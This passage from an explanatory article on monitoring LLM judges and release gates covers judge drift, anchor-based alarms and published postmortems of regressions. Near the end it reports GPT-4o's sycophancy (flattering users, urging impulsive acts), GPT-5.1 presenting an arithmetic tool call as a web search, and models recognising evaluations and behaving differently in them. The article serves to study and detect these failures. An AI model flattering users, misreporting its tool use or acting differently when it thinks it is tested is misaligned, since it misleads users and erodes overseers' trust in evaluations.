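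As a compromise, the FAQ suggests splitting a quality into several yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer. Each check has a clear answer, and the team can still track gradual progress, such as from three facts to four. This works well for refund periods and deadlines but less well for tone, which is hard to divide into facts.

### Sending the middle to a person

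A team can also have a person review borderline answers. In the score distribution above, the support assistant could pass the 174 answers with a 4 or 5, fail the ten with a 1 or 2, and send the 16 with a 3 to a person. Until someone reads those 16, the pass rate lies between 87% and 95%. At about $1 per human rating, reading them costs about $16. Review is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong verdict multiplied by its cost is more than the cost of the review.

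The same idea works for whole releases. Based on the probabilities calculated earlier, the team could release any version that scores at least 88.5%, block any that scores below 82%, and have someone read the failed answers for those in between. The new prompt's 87% falls in the middle band, and reading its 26 failures takes less than two hours. Maiorano's gate also has a middle band, but for task success it runs from 56% to 80%, which is below every score the assistant has received.

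A middle band can end up holding every hard decision, particularly if the judge is allowed to answer "unsure". Its size is easier to control when it is based on scores or on disagreement between repeated runs. MagicSchool keeps split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list so that they don't crowd out the unanimous failures. These methods don't catch wrong answers that the judge confidently passes, so people also need to read a random sample of the answers above the band.

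## When the score moves, what has changed?

Suppose the support assistant is live, and its judge passes 88% of conversations in October and 84% in November. The judge scored 2,000 conversations each month, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the team can't yet tell whether customers are getting worse answers, because at least seven things can move a score:

| What may have changed | Example | Evidence for it |
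|---|---|---|
| The application | A new prompt leaves out return deadlines | The drop starts with a release, and the old version still does better on the same questions |
| The model behind it | The supplier updates the model | Prompt and code are the same, but new answers to the test suite score lower than stored ones when the same judge marks both |
| Customers' questions | A sale brings more disputes | The test suite score is steady, but the mix of live topics has changed |
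| The judge model | The team moves to a newer version | Stored answers get different marks from before |
| The judge's prompt | Someone adds a line about tone | Stored answers get different marks until the team restores the old prompt |
| The human standard | The returns team starts to insist on deadlines | Raters who relabel old answers, without seeing the old labels, disagree with them |
| The test suite | The questions assume last year's policy, or nearly every answer passes | Test suite scores and human ratings of live answers move apart |

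Most of these checks vary one possible cause and hold everything else constant. They only work if the team has stored the full text of old answers, along with the versions of the assistant, judge and rubric behind each score. A team that has kept only the monthly pass rate can't tell the seven possible causes apart.

### Two meanings of judge drift

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the human standard. People use the term for two different faults. The judge may change because someone has replaced its model or edited its prompt. Or the judge may stay the same but do worse because the cases have changed. For example, a judge that checks refund periods well may agree with people much less often once the shop starts selling subscriptions.

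Rescoring old answers shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether an unchanged judge is bad at subscription questions, because the old answers don't include any. People have to label recent conversations to find that out.

Changing the judge can raise or lower scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured five version changes on 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. The average mark rose in two cases and fell in three, by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average mark was 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4.6's was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's.

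A new judge can also do more than shift the average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, score the same research proposals:

| Judge change | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
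| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% would happen even if the same judge scored everything twice. Changing the version added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to the turnover, respectively.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher, and these changes nearly canceled out. Mistral's new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a developer who read a few explanations would have noticed nothing wrong.

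The three faults need different responses. Adjusting the scores or the pass mark corrects only a general shift in scoring. If the judge now ranks answers differently, the team has to rescore its old answers. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for the task.

A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports no statistically significant gain in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases. Moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge to a 32-billion-parameter one helped on some benchmarks, but accuracy on another went from 78% to 77%. A team whose judge works has little reason to replace it just because a new version is out.

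### Retuning a judge when the cases change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, study the second kind of drift, in which a fixed judge loses agreement with people as the cases change. Their system collects human ratings of cases the judge has scored and periodically uses them to revise the judge's prompt. In one method, a stronger model writes twelve candidate rubrics and the system keeps the one that performs best. Other methods rewrite the instructions or choose examples to include in the prompt.

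The test used conversations from online shops, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each simulated stream had 500 conversation turns, and the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The system revised the prompt six times. The last revision before the change came at turn 163, and the first one after it came at turn 265.

These are the results of two methods on one type of stream, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge. The figures compare the judge's average error with that of the original, unrevised prompt:

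| Method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics | 58% lower | 12% higher | 11% lower | 25% lower |
| New instructions and examples | 51% lower | 21% lower | 26% lower | 27% lower |

Retuning eventually helped again, but the rubric had gone from much better than the original prompt to worse than it. On these streams, the rubric's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points on the five-point scale as the cases changed. Working back from the percentages, the original prompt's error fell over the same period from about 0.9 to about 0.6. The rubric had probably become too closely fitted to the earlier cases, an explanation that Kleinkop and colleagues consider but did not test.

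When the system revised the rubric as soon as the average error over 20 ratings reached 0.4, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when it revised on a fixed schedule. But this assumes that an accurate human rating arrives immediately after every turn. A support team might get a few dozen ratings a week, and some would be wrong. The experiment also used a single benchmark and only three streams per condition.

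A revised judge prompt can also break cases that the old one handled well. Kleinkop and colleagues cite Commey for this risk, but that study tested prompts for applications, not for judges. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from Netflix in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. For one criterion, a retuned rubric caught more bad texts but also rejected more good ones. For another, a simpler tuning method made the judge worse at catching bad texts in every round, so the procedure kept the original rubric almost unchanged.

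Before the support team adopts a new judge prompt, it should therefore run both prompts on the same human-labelled answers and count how many verdicts the new one fixes and how many it breaks. Those answers need to include plenty that the old prompt judged correctly, because a set containing only its past mistakes can't reveal any verdicts that the new prompt breaks.

### Was it the product or the judge?

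When the live score falls, someone could rescore a batch of stored answers by hand to see whether the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to do this continuously. Two monitors run side by side. The product monitor looks for a fall in live scores. A cheap judge marks every conversation, a stronger one marks a random sample, and prediction-powered inference combines their marks. The second monitor checks the stronger judge:

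1. Before monitoring starts, the team puts together an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with frozen human labels. Li's main setup has 200.
2. After every fifth live conversation, the strong judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
3. A program takes the judge's score *y* and the human label *h*, both between 0 and 1, and calculates the gap between them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1: g = (y − h + 1) / 2.
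4. It compares *g* with *q*, the average gap when monitoring began, and multiplies a running total by e = 1 + λ(q − g). The total starts at 1.
5. If the total reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The total works like a gambler's bankroll. The program is betting that the judge has become stricter, and λ is the size of the bet, which it chooses using earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, *g* averages out at *q*, so the bets are fair and the total has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become stricter, *g* is usually below *q* and the total climbs. A second total, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. (Li's text swaps the two directions, but the formula works as described here.)

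For the support assistant, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose that at the start the judge wrongly passed as many anchors as it wrongly failed, so *q* is 0.5, and that the current bet is 0.4. The judge now fails an anchor that people passed:

g = (0 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0

e = 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0) = 1.2

If the judge fails an anchor that people passed, a total of 5 rises to 6. If the judge passes an anchor that people failed, the program multiplies the total by 0.8, which lowers it from 5 to 4. If the judge and the label agree, the total stays at 5.

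The threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria the judge scores and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With a single pass-or-fail verdict and an α of 10%, the threshold is 20. A fair bankroll that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the chance that either of the two bankrolls reaches it is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. With five criteria and the same α, the threshold is 100.

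Small changes take a while to detect. Suppose the judge goes from wrongly failing 2% of the anchors to wrongly failing 12%, and still wrongly passes 2%. With the bet fixed at 0.4, it would take about 170 rescorings, or 850 live conversations, for the total to reach 20.

A stricter judge also lowers the live scores, so the product monitor may raise an alarm before the anchors do. The method therefore waits for a set number of conversations, which Li calls the guard window, before it blames the product:

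| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor | No change |
| Anchors only, or anchors before the end of the guard window | The judge changed |
| Product monitor only, or anchors after the guard window | The product changed |

The reasoning depends on the anchors being old answers. Changes to the assistant can't alter them, so a worse assistant can't set off the anchor alarm except by coincidence.

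### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on about 1,500 assistant answers and about 1,500 summaries, all with human ratings. Li replayed the stored scores as streams of 1,200 items, introduced a change after item 300, and repeated each condition 60 times.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. This moved the average score on each criterion by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, typically 500 to 550 items later. Two of the 60 alarms on assistant answers apparently came before the change, so they were due to chance. With 50 anchors and a rescoring only after every 20th item, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

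The method never blamed the product for this change, but that proves little. The new judge was mostly more lenient, and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. Li therefore ran a harder test with a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most of the scores. There were 120 streams for each dataset, and in half of them the product got worse as well. This is how often the method wrongly gave the product as the only cause:

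| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The stricter prompt lowered the scores for summaries more, so the change showed up sooner in the anchors. A longer window reduces the errors but delays the verdict when the product really is at fault.

Having too few anchors can delay a warning or, worse, lead the method to attribute a change in the judge to the product. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used the smaller set of 50 anchors, the method made this error for 48 of 60 judge changes on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors, the figures were 0 and 5. The product monitor used the strong judge on 30% of live items, so it received the lowered scores much more often than a monitor that rescored one anchor per 20 items. A team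 that samples more live conversations therefore needs to rescore its anchors more often.

The product monitor needs to test each topic and criterion separately. When answers became mildly less helpful on creative writing alone, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even with 30% of items going to the strong judge. At the same rate, a monitor that tested each topic and criterion separately detected it in about 72% of streams. The anchor monitor pools its topics because dividing 200 anchors among them would leave too few for each, so a change in the judge that affected only disputed charges would be harder to detect.

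All of these streams were simulated, and Li chose both judge changes. A supplier's unannounced update might be smaller or affect fewer topics. If the product and the judge change together, the method attributes the score change to the judge, so the team still has to check the product afterwards.

The method also depends on the human standard staying fixed. Suppose the returns team decides that every reply must state the deadline, and someone updates the judge's rubric to match. The judge will start to fail anchors that people passed under the old rule. The alarm will correctly indicate that the judge has moved away from the labels, but the labels need to be updated. Li suggests relabelling the anchors periodically for this reason.

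The anchors can't detect the other kind of judge drift. If an unchanged judge wrongly fails good answers about subscriptions, its marks on the old anchors stay the same while the live score falls. Anyone using this method would then wrongly conclude that the product had got worse.

### Why constant testing raises false alarms

Li compared the betting formula with an ordinary significance test that checked, after every new score, whether the average of the latest anchor scores differed from the baseline. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but on streams in which nothing changed, the repeated tests raised an alarm 75% of the time for assistant answers and 67% of the time for summaries.

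The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test, and repeating the test raises the overall risk, just as testing many slices does. Successive tests on a moving window share most of their data, so their errors overlap and the risk grows more slowly, but each stream was rescored about 240 times. The betting method raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams.

Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method that adds up deviations from the baseline. With a threshold tuned on streams that hadn't changed, it kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of assistant-answer streams and 40% of summary streams.

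A small team can get much of the benefit by testing less often. If it tests once a week for a year and acts only on p-values below 0.001, the chance of any false alarm over the year is about 5%. The stricter limit makes small changes harder to detect, and the schedule only helps if people keep to it. Checking the dashboard every morning and investigating every dip amounts to a daily test with no stated error rate.

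### A weekly review by people

Netflix checks its judges against new human labels each week while it runs tests. The company uses an LLM to write short explanations of why it recommends a title, such as its similarity to something the member has watched. Each of three judges checks one essential requirement. If an explanation fails, the system sends the judge's reason back to the LLM for another attempt, and drops the explanation after three unsuccessful retries.

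Every week, staff draw a sample of about 300 explanations. It includes some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the human label. Kong and colleagues then compare both the judge and the individual raters with that label, measuring sensitivity, specificity and whether the judge rejected bad explanations for the right reason. On each measure, the judge has to meet this condition:

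judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters catch 90%, 94% and 98% of the bad explanations. Their average is 94% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must catch at least 86%. If the raters instead catch 80%, 92% and 98%, the minimum drops to about 72%.

The minimum is meant to move, because a difficult batch should not count against the judge if people struggle with it too. But one careless rater can lower the minimum as much as a difficult batch can, and a standard deviation based on three or four people is very uncertain. Adding a fixed lower limit would stop a bad judge from passing just because the raters did poorly that week.

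If the judge falls below the minimum, Netflix automatically retunes the judge's rubric on the enlarged set of human labels. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the company keeps the old one so that it can roll back. None of this has happened in production yet, because the judges met the minimum on every measure throughout a five-week trial with tens of millions of members.

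The reviewers also found problems that did not show up in the agreement scores. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural settings. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which the raters and judges then follow.

Kong and colleagues also suggest tracking how many explanations pass on the first attempt. They interpret a lasting fall as a problem with the text generator, because a weak generator in their tests had a low pass rate even after 12 retries. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so this interpretation is safe only if the weekly review shows that the judge hasn't changed.

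Commey estimates that each human rating costs at least $1, so having three raters score each of 300 conversations would cost the support team at least $900 a week. The team could rate 50 conversations instead, for at least $150. A random 50 would contain few bad answers, so it could deliberately include more conversations that its judge marked as failing, as long as it accounts for this when estimating the overall pass rate.

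### Pinning the judge

The simplest precaution is to keep the judge fixed. Suppliers offer many models under both a dated name, which refers to one version, and an undated name, which they may later switch to a different version. To pin its judge, a team uses the dated name and keeps the judge's prompt and settings under version control. The same precaution applies to the model behind the assistant.

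Pinning doesn't fully guarantee that the model stays the same. Zhang and Yang point out that a dated name on a supplier's service doesn't prove that the model's weights are frozen, so it's still worth rescoring a few anchors regularly.

Teams also can't keep a hosted judge for long, because providers retire their models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on November 23, 2026 that it would retire the dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, less than 15 months after the date in the model's name. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail once it has retired. OpenAI plans to shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, according to an OpenAI table quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*.

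So neither model could have remained the judge for two years. Once a judge is shut down, nobody can use it to score a new version of the assistant or to check a disputed verdict. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable after scoring the Portuguese essays and before scoring the English ones.

An open-weight judge avoids the problem, because a team can store the model's files and run the model for as long as it likes. But the team has to operate the model itself and may have to accept a less accurate judge.

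### Changing judges without losing the record

Since a hosted judge will eventually have to go, the team should plan a period in which the old and new judges score the same answers. OpenAI keeps a model available between announcing its retirement and shutting it down, so the notice period can serve for this. Suppose the team has changed both its assistant and its judge. It could score both sets of answers with both judges:

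| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant's answers | 88% | 81% |
| New assistant's answers | 91% | 84% |

A dashboard would show a fall from 88% to 84%, but this comes from the switch to a stricter judge. Both judges score the new assistant three points higher than the old one. If the judges had ranked the assistants differently, people would have needed to rate some of the answers.

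An overlap can be fairly small if the judge gives graded scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, when both versions of the judge marked the same 20 essays, the chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts was at least 86%. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. Recalibrating the judge with 100 human-marked essays almost entirely removed a false drop of 133 points, leaving a typical error of about 7 points. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information, so the support team would need more answers.

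Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a switch, with three checks in this order:

1. If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or the judge barely separates good answers from bad ones, don't use it.
2. If the two judges' rankings differ more than either judge's rankings do when it scores everything twice, rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
3. If the ranking holds but more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark, adjust the scores.

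The limits are provisional because the researchers set them after seeing some of their data. The "same score" rule makes sense only for graded scores, since a good pass-or-fail judge may give most anchors the same verdict.

A small anchor set can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a shift. When Zhang and Yang switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of their 48 anchors crossed the pass mark, but 33% of the wider pool of proposals did. Adjusting the scores with the anchors only reduced this to 19%. Many of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed, and ordinary proposals may lie closer to the pass mark. The support team's anchors should therefore include plenty of typical and borderline replies.

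### Refreshing the test suite

A test suite can go out of date even if nobody edits it. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and the reference answer still gives 30, every correct reply will fail. A suite can also become too easy. Once the assistant passes 196 of the 200 questions, an improvement can add at most four passes. Developers may also have tuned the prompt to those questions, and a much lower pass rate on a random set of recent customer questions would be a sign of this.

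New questions make the suite relevant again, but its scores can no longer be compared with previous ones, as happened with the 40 extra disputes in the earlier example. Netflix's benchmark has the same problem because it gains about 300 rated explanations each week.

The support team can keep its scores comparable by replacing questions in batches and running the live assistant on both the old and new suites at each changeover. If the same version passes 98% of the old suite and 88% of the new one, the ten-point difference comes from the questions and perhaps a little chance. The team then compares the next version's score on the new suite with 88%. Adding ten points to every later score to continue the old chart would be a mistake, because the gap between the suites might be larger or smaller for another version.

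Keeping about half of the questions through several batches lets the team compare versions over a longer period. If a policy change makes the reference answer to one of these questions wrong, the team should correct it and rescore the stored answers from earlier versions, or leave that question out of the comparison. The earlier versions followed the old policy, so a failure under the new one is not evidence of how good they were at the time.

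Zhang and Yang cite a more formal method, fixed-parameter calibration, which keeps the estimated difficulty of the old questions fixed and uses those estimates to place the new questions on the same scale. Estimating difficulty requires results from many models, which the publisher of a public benchmark may have. A support team with a handful of past versions usually won't, and will do better with the shared questions.

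## When has a product passed its checks and still got worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that passed their tests but made a product worse. Three of these accounts cover ChatGPT in April 2025, Claude in August and September 2025, and the programming assistant Claude Code in March and April 2026. Each describes which signals had looked good, what was wrong, how the company found out and what it changed afterwards.

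### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a tendency to please users instead of answering them honestly. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran test sets covering skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. It ran safety tests, which could block a launch and mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. In-house experts talked to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The update generally did well on the test sets, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

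None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then used the same kind of feedback to judge it. Since users sometimes reward agreeable answers, a model trained to earn their approval can do well in such a test without being more helpful. OpenAI also suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone.

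OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

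That commitment could block many good updates, depending on how often testers are wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how many good updates had also felt slightly off to someone. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers voice doubts about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. Blocking every flagged update would then be worthwhile only if releasing a bad update did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as blocking a good one (27 / 8). That may well be true of a model that people consult about their health and relationships. A company can also respond to a vague doubt by testing for another day, which is a much smaller loss than abandoning the update.

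### Claude, August and September 2025

The problems described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, came from the infrastructure that runs the models, not from the models themselves.

On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

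Like a loss on any small slice, a fault this rare barely moves the average. Even if every affected answer fails, a normal pass rate of *p* falls by only f × p, where *f* is the share of requests affected. For a product that normally passes 88% of the time, the limits are:

| Share of requests affected | Lowest possible pass rate | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 87.3% | 0.7 points |
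| 16% | 73.9% | 14.1 points |

A team would need about 34,000 scored answers from before the fault and 34,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point fall. A 200-case suite sent through the same servers would contain 1.6 affected cases on average, and one run in five would contain none.

The fault was much more noticeable to some users than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

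Anthropic introduced two more faults in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a change to how Claude picks each word, which exposed an older bug in the software that compiles code for Google's chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word. It came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

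Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August as the complaints became more frequent. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change.

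Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults because the results were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program will pass an attempt in which Claude made an error and then fixed it, even though a user would have had to wait longer.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Live tests would have helped most after August 29, when the routing fault was common enough to noticeably lower the average score.

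It also added a check for unexpected characters, which can detect much rarer faults than a pass rate can. If a fault put Thai text into 0.8% of English replies, a sample of 1,000 English replies would contain about eight with Thai text, compared with almost none normally. The number of failures counted in the sample's pass rate could easily rise by eight through chance.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

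Users of Claude Code complained for weeks in early 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes. One was a deliberate trade-off and the other two were faults.

The trade-off concerned how long Claude reasons before it acts. At the default setting, high effort, it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it told users about the change. The tests had measured the loss in quality correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic made high effort the default again on April 7.

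The first fault was a bug in how Claude Code handled resumed sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so Claude can refer back to why it made a change. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, Anthropic tried to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. The bug caused this to happen on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices.

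The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. To trigger it, a test had to resume a session after a long break. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude's reasoning appeared on screen and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

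The other fault also involved a request for shorter replies, like the support team's. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for weeks, found no regressions, and released it on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and scored the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Seeing the drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or their margins of error.

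Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality, and said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

### Why the checks missed them

The failures had different causes, and a larger test suite would have helped with only some of them:

| Change | Time before the fix | Why it got through |
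|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | No test measured sycophancy, and good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Claude routing fault | 30 days | It was too rare at first, and depended on which live server handled a request |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 34 days | Tests showed the loss, but Anthropic accepted it |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | It needed a resumed session, and staff versions behaved differently |
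| Claude Code, length limit | 4 days | The evaluations used before release missed the loss |

Adding test cases helps reveal faults that are too rare to show up in the existing suite, but not faults that the rubric doesn't cover or the test setup never triggers. For example, scoring 34,000 answers for accuracy would still give no information about flattery. When people doubt a product despite its good scores, somebody has to find out what the scores leave out before relying on them.

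The length limit falls between a missing quality and a missing case, because Anthropic already tested coding ability, but its evaluations had too few tasks that the limit would harm or were too noisy to show the loss. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured how much one well-chosen case can help. LLMs repaired programs broken by a change in software they relied on, and a gate that tested the repairs only on typical inputs released 41% of the wrong ones. When one input exercised the documented change, the gate released 6.5% of the wrong repairs and almost as many correct ones as before.

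The benefit was smaller with stronger models, which already made fewer wrong repairs. Still, the approach takes little work and is easy to copy. Before asking for shorter replies, the support team could add a few test questions that need a long answer, such as one about returning three items with different deadlines.

### Later cases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, another quality that nobody had thought to measure. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar towards them, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to count the mentions. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

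The cause was a training reward for playful language, meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. It was mostly harmless, and a program could easily have counted the words, but no evaluation had detected it.

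GPT-5.1 also had a more serious fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used a web browsing tool to do arithmetic but presented this to the user as a search.

In October 2025, the developers of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex investigated users' complaints that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found smaller issues and gradual shifts in behavior, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of how much quality has changed.

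Other incidents can't be classified because too little information about them is public. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a possible problem with one of its models. The initial notice gave no cause and did not make clear whether the answers were worse or just slower.

### Testing on real conversations before release

One way to make tests more like production is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this:

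1. It samples recent conversations from users who allow such use, and removes identifying information.
2. It cuts each conversation just before one of the assistant's replies, and has the new model write that reply instead.
3. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of bad behavior, and LLM judges count the known kinds.
4. After release, the same judges score real conversations, which shows how accurate the forecasts were.

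Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of bad behavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's release. The replays correctly predicted whether the behavior would become more or less common in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right, about as many as guessing would.

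Williams and colleagues say the audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but this was tested only after OpenAI knew about the fault.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall, because many of the rates had hardly moved. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Although the simulation was built from real conversations, most of that error came from differences between it and the live system, such as how tools responded.

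OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays also regenerate only one reply per conversation, so they would probably miss a fault like Claude Code's lost reasoning, which built up over many turns.

Replaying 2,000 recent conversations with a new prompt and scoring the replies with an LLM judge would cost the support team about $20 to $100 at Commey's prices. Someone should also read a sample of the replies without a rubric, because the judge will report only the problems its instructions cover.

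### Models that recognise tests

Realistic test cases also matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

A model that recognises a test does not always do better on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

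Models seem less likely to detect a test when its cases come from real use. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of cases in traditional coding evaluations. A customer-support test suite copied from customers' messages, typing errors included, should therefore predict live behavior better than one written by developers.

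### How often do gates fail?

These cases show how a gate can miss a regression, but not how often that happens. A company has to explain itself when customers notice that a product has got worse, but it has little reason to publish anything when a gate blocks a bad version before customers see it. Failures that nobody notices also go unreported, and they may be more common at small companies, which have fewer users to complain.

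Few publications report how many versions or runs a gate successfully blocked, and the reported numbers are small. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* stopped two of 38 runs. Maiorano's other gate rejected four versions, all of which had been made worse on purpose. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, but does not say how many candidates its checks stopped.

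The published explanations also come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The explanations are still fairly credible because the companies admit embarrassing mistakes and give exact dates. The companies choose which incidents to explain, and that choice introduces more bias than the explanations do.

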